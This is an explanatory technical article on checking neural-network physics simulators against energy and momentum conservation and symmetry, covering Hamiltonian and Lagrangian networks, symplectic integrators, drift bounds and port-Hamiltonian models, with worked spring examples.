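# Checking learned simulators against conservation laws and symmetry constraints

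## Learned simulators, conserved quantities and symmetries

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts how a physical system changes over a short interval of time. Repeatedly feeding its predictions back in as inputs produces a whole trajectory, such as the motion of water in a tank, the atoms of a molecule, a walking robot or the atmosphere. Engineers have traditionally used hand-written programs that solve known equations step by step. Those programs can take years to build and need a lot of computing to run. A network trained on examples of motion can be much faster, and can simulate systems whose equations aren't well known. But nothing in an ordinary network prevents a predicted pendulum from swinging a little higher each time, or keeps the predicted motion otherwise the same when the whole scene is turned to face east instead of north.

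Learned simulators can be checked against a few physical laws that hold whatever the details of the system. An isolated system conserves its total energy and momentum, and its behaviour does not depend on its orientation. Researchers either design networks that cannot break such laws, or train a network and then test whether it obeys them. Both approaches matter most when the simulator is to serve as a *world model*, a model of how an environment evolves that a planner or a safety argument relies on in place of the environment itself.

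### State, step and rollout

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it does next. For a mass on a spring, these are its position and velocity. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) simulated water, sand and a sticky "goop" with up to 20,000 particles, each described by its position, its five latest velocities and a label for its material. They define a simulator as a function s that maps one state to the next, and a *rollout* as the trajectory X₀, s(X₀), s(s(X₀)) and so on, in which only X₀ is real data.

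A network serving as s can either output the next state directly or output a rate of change, such as the acceleration of every particle, which a separate rule, the *integrator*, turns into a new state. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues took the second approach with the simplest integrator, Euler's, in which the new value is the old value plus the step length times the rate. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever smaller steps. Their network defines a derivative, dh/dt = f(h, t), and a standard differential-equation solver integrates it, adjusting its computation to meet a requested error tolerance. Such a model is called a *neural ODE*, for ordinary differential equation.

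A bad rollout from a model of this kind can come from a wrong rate or a coarse integrator, and it helps to know which. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a plain network to output the rates of change of a frictionless spring. Its rollouts drifted to the wrong energy even though the integrator's tolerance was 10⁻⁹, so the error must come from the network.

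Training mostly goes one step at a time, on pairs of consecutive states, and the resulting one-step errors can be very small. For three-dimensional water, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues report a mean squared error of 8.66 × 10⁻⁹ for a single step and 1.01 × 10⁻² over rollouts of 800 steps. The rollout error is about a million times larger, or about a thousand times larger when measured as a distance. Part of the reason is that the network receives only true states during training. In a rollout it receives its own predictions, which are slightly wrong and unlike the training data, so its errors may be larger. To address this, they added noise to the training inputs so that the network was also trained on imperfect states.

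### Energy, momentum and phase space

A *conserved quantity*, or invariant, is a function of the state that keeps its value along every true trajectory. The standard small example is a mass on a spring, with the mass and the stiffness both set to 1. Write q for the displacement and p for the momentum. The energy is

H = (p² + q²)/2,

where the first part is the energy of motion and the second is the energy stored in the spring. Physicists call the energy, written as a function of positions and momenta, the *Hamiltonian*. Hamilton's equations turn it into a law of motion:

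dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the spring, Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. The first says that the mass moves at a rate set by its momentum, and the second that the spring pulls it back. H is therefore conserved, since dH/dt = q·(dq/dt) + p·(dp/dt) = qp − pq = 0. The terms cancel in the same way for any Hamiltonian that does not depend explicitly on time.

The plane with axes q and p is the *phase space* of the spring, and each point in it is a complete state. Because q² + p² stays constant, every trajectory is a circle around the origin, which the state completes in a time of 2π. *A Geometric Approach to Structure-Preserving Integrators for Mechanical Systems* (Vivek, Martin de Diego and Banavar, 2026) explains geometrically why the state stays on its circle. The gradient of H points in the direction in which energy rises fastest. Hamilton's equations rotate the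 gradient by 90 degrees to give the direction of motion, so the state moves along a contour of equal energy.

Larger systems have more invariants. Two bodies orbiting each other conserve their total energy, momentum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, and angular momentum r₁ × m₁v₁ + r₂ × m₂v₂, where m, r and v are a body's mass, position and velocity. Angular momentum measures rotation about a point, and its conservation confines the orbits to a plane. Given the masses and the force law, an auditor can compute all of these quantities from the predicted states and track them along a rollout without the true trajectory.

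### Symmetry, and when it yields a conservation law

A function is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way. For example, if F gives the force on each particle in a cloud, rotating the cloud should rotate the forces with it. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, write the condition as F(θ(x)) = T F(x), where θ acts on the input and T on the output. In the particle example, both are the same rotation. If F instead gives the cloud's energy, a single number that rotation should leave unchanged, T does nothing and the property is called *invariance*.

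If two rotations each satisfy the condition, then so do their reverses and the result of applying one after the other. A set of transformations is a *group* if it contains the "do nothing" transformation and is closed under combination and reversal. *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2021) deals with three kinds of transformation that matter for particles: shifting them all by the same amount, rotating or reflecting them, and renumbering them.

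*Invariant Variation Problems* (Noether, 1918) proves that continuous symmetries give rise to conserved quantities in systems whose motion follows from a variational principle. In mechanics, such a system has a *Lagrangian*, a function of positions and velocities (usually kinetic minus potential energy), and the true path makes the integral of the Lagrangian over time stationary. If a continuous group of transformations with *n* independent parameters leaves that integral unchanged, the motion has *n* conserved quantities. In the standard cases, symmetry under shifts in time gives conservation of energy, shifts in space give momentum, and rotations give angular momentum.

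For example, suppose two particles on a line have a potential energy V that depends only on their separation q₁ − q₂, so shifting both particles by the same distance leaves the energy unchanged. By Hamilton's equations, the force on the first particle is −V′ and the force on the second is +V′. These forces cancel, so the total momentum is conserved.

The condition about the Lagrangian is easy to forget, but symmetry in the equation of motion alone does not guarantee conservation. Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, gives the example of a particle slowed by friction, with the equation m·d²q/dt² = −k·dq/dt. The equation is the same everywhere and at all times, yet the particle loses both momentum and energy. An equivalent equation does have a Lagrangian, but that Lagrangian contains a factor that grows with time, so it lacks the time symmetry. Brown also notes that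 the theorem does not cover discrete symmetries such as reflection.

A learned simulator can be equivariant and still violate conservation laws. Suppose a network outputs the forces on the two particles above as arbitrary functions of their separation. The forces do not change when both particles shift by the same amount, as the symmetry requires. But they are not derived from a potential energy, so both can point the same way, and the pair then accelerates without any external force.

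### Why a small error per step settles little

The spring shows how far one-step accuracy and long-run behaviour can come apart, and it needs no neural network. Apply Euler's integrator (the *explicit* Euler method) with a step of 0.1:

new q = q + 0.1p, new p = p − 0.1q.

Starting from q = 1, p = 0, the first step lands at (1, −0.1). The exact answer is (0.9950, −0.0998). The miss is 0.005, half a percent of the size of the swing, and most one-step tests would pass it. Now square the two updates and add them. The cross terms cancel and leave

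(new q)² + (new p)² = 1.01 (q² + p²).

So every step multiplies the energy by 1.01, whatever the starting state. After 100 steps, or about one and a half swings, the energy has grown by a factor of 2.7. After 1,000 steps, the factor is about 21,000. This sustained change in a quantity that should stay constant is called *energy drift*. *Numerical Cosmology* (2025) derives the general factor per step, 1 + ω²Δt² for a spring of frequency ω and a step Δt, and concludes that particle orbits never stay bound when the same method simulates matter under gravity. A shorter step slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With a step of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the energy still grows by a factor of 1.65 in the time covered by the first 100 steps above.

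The damage builds up because the errors all push the energy in the same direction. Random errors of 1% in either direction would mostly cancel, typically leaving the energy within about 10% of its starting value after 100 steps. A one-step error score can't distinguish methods whose errors are the same size but affect the energy differently. Implicit Euler, which uses the rate at the end of the step instead of the beginning, has the same first-step error as explicit Euler, 0.005, but it divides the energy by 1.01 at each step, so the swing dies away. Symplectic Euler, the simplest of the integrators that preserve the geometry of Hamiltonian motion, also has a first-step error of 0.005, but it keeps the energy within about 5% of its starting value indefinitely.

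A general bound makes the missing ingredient explicit. *SJEPA* (2026) gives a version for learned models. Let δ be the largest one-step error anywhere in the relevant region, and let L be the most by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. Starting from a correct state, the error after h steps is at most

δ (Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply hδ if L = 1. For explicit Euler on the spring, δ is 0.005 and L is about 1.005. The bound after 100 steps is 0.646, and the actual error is also 0.646, so in this case the worst does happen. With the same δ and an L of 1.1 the bound would be close to 700. A test set gives only an average of the one-step error over the states in it. The bound needs the maximum over a whole region, and L besides.

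Trained networks behave similarly. In the pendulum tests of *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a neural ODE's error rose from 0.0085 at the first step to 1.36 at the thirty-second, and the model with the lowest one-step error deteriorated quickly after that step. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published simulator of a four-legged robot and compared two ways of training it. Training on single steps gave better predictions one step ahead, but training on the model's own rollouts gave better predictions at 368 steps on all ten held-out episodes. Pruning 30% of the network's weights kept 90% of its skill one step ahead but only 39% at 100 steps (two seconds). The audit covers one robot, one gait and simulated data, but the reversal between the two training methods is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

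### Building a law in, penalising violations, testing afterwards

A known law can be used at three points. The designer can build it into the network so that it holds for every setting of the weights, which is called a *structural guarantee*. The trainer can add a penalty for violations to the training loss. An auditor can measure violations in the finished model, for instance by tracking the energy along a rollout, or by rotating an input and checking whether the output rotates to match.

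Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared building conservation laws into a network with penalizing violations during training. Both versions stood in for clouds and convection in a climate model and were meant to obey four conservation laws. In the built-in version, the network computed all but four of its outputs, and the conservation equations determined the rest. The laws then held to about a billionth of a percent, and the prediction error stayed within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. With the penalty, putting more weight on the laws improved conservation but worsened the fit. Beucler and colleagues also caution that obeying the laws did not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate, and this limitation applies to all such designs.

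Adding a penalty for constraint violations can make a network's fit much worse while barely reducing the violations. In a chemical distillation problem in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), an unconstrained network fitted the data with a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ but violated the known constraints by 0.24. With a penalty at the weight that gave the best fit, the violation was 0.21 and the error rose to 2.4 × 10⁻³.

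Building a law into a simulator has a less obvious drawback, which is that checking the final output against that law no longer tests what the network has learned. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, trained an atmosphere model with a final stage that rescaled its rainfall so that the global water budget balanced. The corrected budget balanced to machine precision at every step, so checking it would not have revealed that the network's own rainfall was getting worse. Over 18 rounds of training, that rainfall went from 4% too low to 20% too low, and the correction grew from 2.4% to 24%. Training could not fix this because it scored only the corrected rainfall. If the network had doubled its rainfall, the correction factor would have halved and the score would have stayed the same. Once Chapman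 and colleagues scored the uncorrected rainfall and penalised its imbalance, the correction fell below 1% within one round.

Some safety proposals, including Guaranteed Safe AI, would have a verifier prove that an AI system's actions are acceptable according to a world model, and such a proof is only as reliable as the model. A structural guarantee rules out a class of wrong trajectories everywhere, including in situations the training data never covered, but it still allows wrong trajectories that satisfy the constraint. For example, a simulator of the spring with H = p² + q² in place of (p² + q²)/2 conserves energy but runs at twice the true speed. A quarter of the way through the first oscillation, it puts the mass at the far end when it should be passing through the middle. A penalty makes violations rarer on states like those in training but gives no guarantee for other states. In testing,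 a rollout that gains energy without a source is certainly wrong, but one that conserves energy has passed only a single check from a single starting state.

Even an accurate simulator may not serve its purpose. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the robot simulator on data from a separate physics model. All 18 predicted that model's behavior better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced walking controllers that failed in that model. So we should judge each kind of evidence, whether a proof about an architecture, an experiment, an audit or a bound on a particular network, by how far it goes toward showing that a simulator is right about the things the safety argument needs, and not only that it obeys some laws.

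## Theory: what Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks guarantee

A Hamiltonian network conserves an energy whatever its weights are. A Lagrangian network does too, except at states where its equations of motion break down. Both guarantees apply to the *learned energy*, the function the network ends up with, which may differ from the system's true energy. They also assume that the computer solves the network's equations exactly. In practice the learned energy is somewhat wrong and the computer takes finite steps, and both errors weaken the guarantee.

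### A Hamiltonian network, step by step

An ordinary network for the mass on a spring takes in q and p and outputs their two rates of change. The network that Greydanus and colleagues designed takes in the same two numbers and outputs a single one, Ĥ(q, p). Nobody tells it the energy of any state. It learns Ĥ from rates of change alone:

1. The network computes Ĥ for a state in the training data.
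2. Automatic differentiation, the procedure that normally finds how a loss depends on a network's weights, finds how Ĥ depends on the inputs. This gives ∂Ĥ/∂q and ∂Ĥ/∂p.
3. Hamilton's equations turn these into predicted rates, dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p and dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q.
4. The loss measures how far the predicted rates are from the observed ones, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce it.

In a rollout, an integrator repeats the first three steps at each new state and uses the predicted rates to advance the state. Where Greydanus and colleagues had no exact rates to train on, they estimated them from the differences between successive observations.

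Conservation of Ĥ follows from the third step, just as conservation of H followed from Hamilton's equations for the real spring:

dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0.

With many positions and momenta, the same cancellation happens in each pair. The proof requires Ĥ to be differentiable and not to take time as an input. It does not depend on the training data, so a network with random weights conserves its Ĥ as exactly as a trained one. A constant Ĥ also does not guarantee bounded motion. For example, with Ĥ = (p² − q²)/2, q and p grow exponentially from q = p = 1 while Ĥ stays at zero.

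Hamilton's equations also preserve volume in phase space. The derivative of dq/dt with respect to q cancels the derivative of dp/dt with respect to p, so the flow has zero divergence. A set of starting states may stretch and fold as it evolves, but its volume stays the same. Friction shrinks that volume because it brings every starting state towards the same state of rest. A plain Hamiltonian network therefore cannot reproduce friction exactly, whatever its weights.

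### The Lagrangian version, and where it breaks down

Velocities are often easier to observe than momenta. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, therefore had a network output the Lagrangian L(q, v), where q stands for the positions and v for the velocities. The true path satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

To get a simulator from this, one has to solve for the acceleration a. Let M be the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the velocities (the velocity *Hessian*), and let C be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, once in velocity and once in position. The chain rule turns the left side into Ma + Cv, so

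a = M⁻¹(∂L/∂q − Cv).

For the spring, L = (v² − q²)/2, which gives M = 1, C = 0 and the correct acceleration, a = −q. Automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives, and training compares a with observed accelerations.

The energy that goes with a Lagrangian is E = v·∂L/∂v − L, which for the spring is (v² + q²)/2. When one differentiates E along a trajectory, the terms containing the acceleration cancel and leave

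dE/dt = v·[d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂q].

The bracket is zero whenever the Euler–Lagrange equation holds, so the network conserves its own E, again provided that L does not take time as an input.

All this requires M to have an inverse. If M is singular, some accelerations are undetermined or don't exist. Cranmer and colleagues prevent a crash by using the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix and is zero for a zero matrix. The program keeps running, but the proof no longer applies. For example, if a network learns L = −q²/2, which doesn't depend on velocity, then M = 0, the pseudoinverse gives a = 0, and the mass coasts at constant speed. Its energy, E = q²/2, grows without limit as it moves away.

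The choice of activation function can make M singular. ReLU, the most common one, makes a network's output piecewise linear in its inputs, so M is zero almost everywhere. Cranmer and colleagues rejected it for that reason and chose softplus, which is smooth. A nearly singular M also causes problems because its inverse amplifies errors. If M is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the bracket that the inverse multiplies becomes an error of 10 in the acceleration. One remedy is to fix the kinetic energy as ½v·M(q)v and construct M(q) so that it is always positive definite, and therefore invertible. This makes the network less general because, as Cranmer and colleagues point out, a charged particle in a magnetic field and a particle near the speed of light don't have kinetic energies of this form.

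Constraints can make M singular in every state. *Lagrangian neural networks for nonholonomic mechanics* (Díaz, Salomone and Zuccalli, 2025) considers systems such as a rolling wheel, where a constraint restricts the velocities. One classical treatment adds an extra variable to the Lagrangian for each constraint. The velocities of these extra variables never appear in the Lagrangian, so M always has rows of zeros. In the paper's examples, ordinary Lagrangian networks that ignored the constraint drifted into forbidden velocities even from permitted starting states. Díaz and colleagues instead put the known constraint into the formula for the acceleration.

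The two constructions also differ in the coordinates they need. A Hamiltonian network requires *canonical* coordinates, in which each position is paired with the momentum p = ∂L/∂v. For the spring, this is mass times velocity. If the inertia m(q) depends on position, as it does for a robot arm that folds, the true acceleration is −(m′v²/2 + V′)/m, where V is the potential energy and a prime means a derivative in q. In the coordinates q and v, this motion has divergence −m′v/m. A Hamiltonian network trained on q and v always has divergence zero in those coordinates, so it can't fit the motion however long it trains. A Lagrangian network accepts any positions, including angles, together with their velocities. *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-to-one correspondence between velocities and momenta as the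 condition for the two descriptions to be equivalent everywhere.

### How far the true energy can drift

A network can predict motion correctly and still learn an energy that differs from the true one. Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, trained Lagrangian networks on simulated oscillators. The networks predicted the accelerations correctly, but the learned Lagrangians did not match the textbook ones. Judged by eye, they fitted the form A(L + dF/dt) + C, where L is the textbook Lagrangian, F is a function of position, and A and C are constants. Every Lagrangian of this form gives the same motion. The F term drops out of the energy, which becomes A·E − C, where E is the true energy. For the frictionless oscillator without noise, A was 0.15, so a true energy change of one joule would appear as 0.15 joules in the learned energy.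 An auditor should therefore measure drift by computing the true energy from the predicted positions and velocities, where its formula is known, rather than by using the learned energy.

A Hamiltonian network with correct momenta has less freedom. The observed rates fix the whole gradient of Ĥ, so a perfect fit determines Ĥ up to a constant, and Greydanus and colleagues observed such an offset. For an imperfect fit, suppose the gradients of Ĥ and H differ by at most ε throughout some region of phase space. Hamilton's equations rotate a gradient without changing its length, so the predicted rates are also wrong by at most ε. How does this error affect the true energy H along a rollout?

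One bound holds for any model with rates accurate to ε, whether or not it has a Hamiltonian. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, derive it by writing the model's rates as the true rates plus an error e. The true rates don't change H, so dH/dt is just ∇H·e, which is at most ε times the length of ∇H. If G is the greatest length of ∇H in the region, then after a time T

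|change in H| ≤ εGT.

So the drift grows at most linearly in time, as long as the trajectory stays in the region.

For a Hamiltonian network there is a second bound, which doesn't grow with time. Let D = Ĥ − H be the error in the learned energy. Ĥ keeps its value along the rollout, so any change in H must be offset by an opposite change in D. The gradient of D is at most ε, so D can change by at most ε times the straight-line distance between the starting state and the current one. If the region is convex, the straight line lies inside it, and

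|change in H| ≤ ε × (diameter of the region)

for as long as the trajectory remains there.

Gruver and colleagues warn against arguments of this second kind because small errors in a gradient can add up to a very large error in the function. They are right for an unbounded region, but within a bounded convex region the errors can add up to at most ε times the diameter. They also found in tests that the energy error of Hamiltonian networks grew roughly linearly. This is compatible with the bound, because a poorly fitted network's error may take a long time to reach it.

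For the spring, the second bound can grow larger than the initial energy. Suppose the spring starts at q = 1, p = 0, where H = 0.5, and ε = 0.01 inside a disc of radius 1.5 around the origin. The length of ∇H is the distance from the origin, so G = 1.5 and the linear bound is 0.015T. After ten swings it allows a change of 0.94, almost twice the initial energy. An unstructured model can come close to the bound. If its only error is an outward push of size 0.01, the radius grows by 0.01 per unit of time. After 50 units (eight swings) the mass reaches the edge of the disc with H = 1.125, a change of 0.625 where the bound allows 0.75.

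For a Hamiltonian network with the same ε, the cap is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The condition about staying in the region is no longer needed, because the state would have to gain 0.625 in energy to leave the disc, which is far more than the cap. The cap is also nearly tight. With Ĥ = H + 0.01q, the gradient error is exactly 0.01 everywhere, and the mass moves on a circle centred at q = −0.01. On the far side it reaches q = −1.02, where H is 0.5202, a change of 0.0202, which is exactly ε times the distance from the starting point.

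In other systems, a region of constant energy may extend to infinity, as it does for two bodies with enough energy to escape each other. A small ε near the start then doesn't guarantee that the trajectory stays where ε is small. Convexity also matters. The spring data of Greydanus and colleagues had energies between 0.2 and 1, so the noise-free states lie in a ring with a hole of radius 0.63. A network may be badly wrong inside the hole, so the comparison has to follow a path around it. For opposite points on the unit circle, the path is about 2.4 long instead of 2, and the bound rises in proportion.

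Neither bound limits the timing error. Suppose Ĥ is 1.00667 times H. The gradient error is again at most 0.01 in the disc and H doesn't drift, but the mass swings 0.67% too fast, and after 75 swings it is at the opposite end from where it should be. Gruver and colleagues note that in chaotic systems, errors in the state can grow exponentially even while the energy error grows only linearly.

### What survives finite time steps

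An integrator with finite steps does not follow Hamilton's equations exactly, and a poor one can break the guarantee of energy conservation. With explicit Euler, even a perfectly learned spring would gain 1% in energy at every time step of 0.1. *Symplectic* integrators, which preserve the geometry of Hamiltonian motion, do better, and a little algebra shows why for the simplest one.

Take symplectic Euler on the spring with step h, updating the momentum first:

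new p = p − hq, new q = q + h(new p).

Write P and Q for the new values, so that p = P + hq and q = Q − hP. Then

P² + Q² − hPQ = P² + Qq = P² + q² + hPq = Pp + q² = p² + q² − hpq.

The method conserves p² + q² − hpq exactly, but not H. For h below 2, the contours of this quantity are ellipses, so the state stays near the true circle forever. Starting from q = 1, p = 0 with h = 0.1, H varies between 0.476 and 0.526. At h = 2 and above, the contours are no longer closed, and the energy can grow without limit.

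*Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024) explains where the conserved quantity comes from. The update applies two exact Hamiltonian motions in turn, one driven only by the potential energy and the other only by the kinetic energy. Each preserves area in the phase plane, so the combination does too, whereas a step of explicit Euler with h = 0.1 enlarges every area by 1%. The combined step is the exact motion of a slightly different system, with a *modified Hamiltonian* H̃. *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (Offen and Ober-Blöbaum, 2021) gives its first terms as H − (h/2)(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + …, which for the spring is (p² + q² − hpq)/2 plus smaller corrections. Those corrections make the simulated mass swing 0.04% too fast, so it is half a swing ahead after about 1,200 swings.

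For systems other than the spring, the result is slightly weaker. Choudhary and colleagues state the underlying theorem that if the Hamiltonian H is smooth and the method symplectic, every term in the equation that the numerical solution effectively follows comes from a modified Hamiltonian. For a method of order r, this is H plus a correction proportional to hʳ plus higher powers of h. The series usually diverges, so numerical analysts cut it off after a number of terms proportional to 1/h. If the Hamiltonian has a convergent power series (is *analytic*), the resulting error is exponentially small. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum state that, as a result, if the trajectory stays in a bounded region, the error in H oscillates within a band whose width is proportional to hʳ for exponentially long times. With a non-symplectic method, the error generally also grows in proportion to time. *Symplectic integrators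 in sub-Riemannian geometry* gives the length of the guaranteed interval as of order exp(h₀/2h), where h₀ is a constant of the system, so halving the step squares the exponential factor. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner use the same analysis to explain other good behaviour of a popular symplectic method, including errors that grow only linearly in systems close to exactly solvable ones.

In a learned simulator, the integrator acts on Ĥ, so the theorem limits the drift of Ĥ, and the gradient bound then limits the drift of H. For the spring with h = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds together limit the change in H to roughly 0.06, or 11% of its starting value, however long the run.

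The theorem's conditions are easier to meet for textbook Hamiltonians than for learned ones. Networks with tanh or softplus activations are analytic, but ReLU networks aren't even smooth. The step must also be short compared with the fastest oscillation in the system, and Hairer notes in *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration* that the theory breaks down for highly oscillatory problems. Ĥ can have fast ripples even when its gradient error is small. For example, adding 0.00001·sin(1000q) to the spring's energy changes the gradient by at most 0.01, but the ripples are only 0.006 apart, so a step of 0.1 usually skips many of them. Each step then picks up an almost arbitrary force error of up to 0.01, and the continuous-time cap of 0.03 may no longer hold.

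Symplectic Euler is easy to compute when the energy splits into a part that depends only on momentum and a part that depends only on position. A single network Ĥ(q, p) generally doesn't split this way, even if the true energy does. Some designers use separate networks for the two parts. *Variational Integrator Graph Networks for Learning Energy Conserving Dynamical Systems* (Desai, Roberts and Mattheakis, 2021) learns only the potential energy, since the form of the kinetic energy is usually known. Choudhary and colleagues keep a general Ĥ and use the *implicit midpoint rule*, which computes the rates of change at the point halfway between the old state and the new one. The new state then appears on both sides of the equation, so the program finds it by repeated approximation. If the program stops after a fixed number of rounds, the step is symplectic only up to the remaining error.

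Many designs, including those of Desai and of Choudhary, also run the integrator during training and compare predicted with observed states, so they don't need measured rates. The best possible Ĥ then differs from the true H in a way that cancels the integrator's error. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum call this Ĥ the *inverse modified Hamiltonian*. For the spring and momentum-first symplectic Euler, it is approximately (p² + q²)/2 + (h/2)pq, so a network that predicts every observation perfectly at h = 0.1 has a learned energy that differs from the true one by up to about 5%. If someone later runs the network with a different step, the errors no longer cancel. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum recover the true H after training with the modified-Hamiltonian formula. The approach depends on the integrator being symplectic. *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators* (2020) proves that a function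 with zero training error exists for symplectic integrators, while for others there may be none.

In general, an integrator cannot be symplectic and also conserve energy exactly. This limit goes back to Ge and Marsden (1988), in *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators*. If energy is the only quantity a system conserves, a fixed-step method with both properties must follow the system's exact trajectories, and only its timing can be wrong. For example, the implicit midpoint rule on the spring is symplectic and conserves p² + q² exactly. The state stays on the right circle in phase space but moves around it too slowly by a fraction h²/12, or 0.08% at h = 0.1. For most systems no practical method follows the exact trajectories, so the designer has to choose between exact energy conservation and symplectic structure.

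### Momentum and angular momentum

A Hamiltonian network that conserves its learned energy Ĥ doesn't necessarily conserve anything else. For example, if Ĥ for two orbiting bodies depends on where the pair is in space, the pair as a whole can speed up while Ĥ stays constant. *Exact conservation laws for neural network integrators of dynamical systems* (Müller, 2023) uses Noether's theorem to conserve other quantities as well. The first layer of its Lagrangian network replaces the positions and velocities with combinations that a chosen symmetry leaves unchanged. The learned Lagrangian L therefore has that symmetry exactly, regardless of the later layers, and the corresponding quantity is conserved. For two interacting particles in three dimensions, symmetry under shifts and rotations conserves three components of momentum and three of angular momentum.

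A single particle moving around a fixed centre shows the mechanism. Let the network see only the three numbers q·q, v·v and q·v, none of which changes under rotation. The momentum is then

∂L/∂v = 2L₁v + L₂q,

where L₁ and L₂ are the derivatives of L with respect to v·v and q·v. The learned angular momentum is q × ∂L/∂v = 2L₁(q × v), because q × q = 0. Its rate of change is v × ∂L/∂v + q × ∂L/∂q, which reduces to L₂(v × q + q × v) = 0.

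As with energy, the conserved quantity is the learned one. It equals the true angular momentum, m(q × v), only if the network has learned that 2L₁ = m. But its direction is right whatever the weights, since 2L₁ is a number. If the learned angular momentum isn't zero, the particle stays exactly in one plane, as a real one would, even if it goes round at the wrong speed. The symmetry has to be in the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian because symmetric forces alone don't guarantee conservation, as in the earlier example of two particles pushing each other in the same direction.

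Conservation of momentum and angular momentum survives discretisation better than conservation of energy does. Ge and Marsden constructed integrators that preserve the geometric structure and the conserved quantities arising from symmetries. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum likewise rely on a discrete version of Noether's theorem for these two quantities.

### Friction and control

Most machines lose energy to friction and gain it from motors. A plain Hamiltonian network can't represent either effect, but it can look as if it does. Rayamajhi and Singal trained one on the position and velocity of a damped oscillator, without time as an input. It predicted the observed rates well, and its energy fell along the recorded motion. This was possible because the damping was weak, with a peak friction force only 2% of the peak spring force. But the conservation proof implies that a rollout of the same network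 would keep its Ĥ constant and never come to rest.

A Hamiltonian network that takes time as an input can describe damping exactly, but it no longer guarantees conservation. The Hamiltonian becomes the mechanical energy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time, and the canonical momentum is the ordinary momentum multiplied by the same factor. In Rayamajhi and Singal's data, this factor reached about 500 and also magnified the measurement noise.

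A simpler extension, which Gruver and colleagues describe, adds a learned force g(q, p)u to the momentum equation, where u is the control signal, or a constant if there is only friction. This fits damped motion, but the learned force may point either way. With g = 0.02p and u = 1, the supposed friction would push the mass along. *Port-Hamiltonian* networks, which Jing, Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning Structure-Preserving Dynamics*, list among the extensions for systems with dissipation, can restore a guarantee by restricting the signs. Write z for the whole state and J for the matrix that turns the gradient of Ĥ into Hamilton's rates. The port-Hamiltonian form is

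dz/dt = (J − R)∇Ĥ + Bu.

The matrix R describes friction and B describes how the controls act, and both may depend on the state. The network outputs a matrix A and sets R = AAᵀ, so R can never have a negative eigenvalue. The terms with J cancel as before, which leaves

dĤ/dt = −‖Aᵀ∇Ĥ‖² + y·u ≤ y·u, where y = Bᵀ∇Ĥ.

The product y·u is the power the controls supply. For the spring with friction b and a motor force u, the equation is dH/dt = −bp² + pu, where pu is force times velocity. So stored energy rises no faster than the motor supplies it, and with the motor off it can't rise.

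This guarantee is weaker than conservation because it puts no limit on losses. If a port-Hamiltonian network trained on a frictionless spring learns a friction of 0.001, its energy halves in about 110 swings without violating the inequality. Both sides of the inequality are learned, so it would still hold even if the model's motor delivered 10% more power than the real one. The inequality restrains the motion only if Ĥ has a lowest value. Otherwise the state can grow without bound even when no energy is supplied, as in the earlier example with Ĥ = (p² − q²)/2. A designer can prevent this by giving Ĥ a lower limit and making it grow in every direction.

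Another family of networks keeps the lost energy in the model as heat. Müller describes these networks, which follow a formalism called GENERIC. They learn an energy and an entropy, and some are built so that the energy stays constant and the entropy never falls.

### What the proofs leave open

Every guarantee above holds even for a network with random weights, so none of them is evidence that training succeeded. The two drift bounds depend on training through ε, but ε has to hold at every state in the region. Test data alone can't establish that, so each network needs a separate proof about its weights.

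The proofs also assume that the system has the form built into the network. If the recorded momenta aren't canonical, or the state leaves out something that affects the motion, such as sloshing fuel, the network conserves an energy that the real system doesn't have. Collisions cause a similar problem because a foot striking the ground changes velocity almost instantly, while a smooth Ĥ gives smooth motion. Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks fitted simulated walking robots poorly.

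System size is a further limit. *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues, 2026) reports that most applications of Hamiltonian networks have stayed at two to five dimensions. It handles larger systems, such as a cloth, by compressing the state into a few variables in a way that preserves the Hamiltonian structure, and learning an energy for those variables. The guarantee then covers only the compressed motion. If the compression discards fine wrinkles, any energy in them is missing from the first step onwards.

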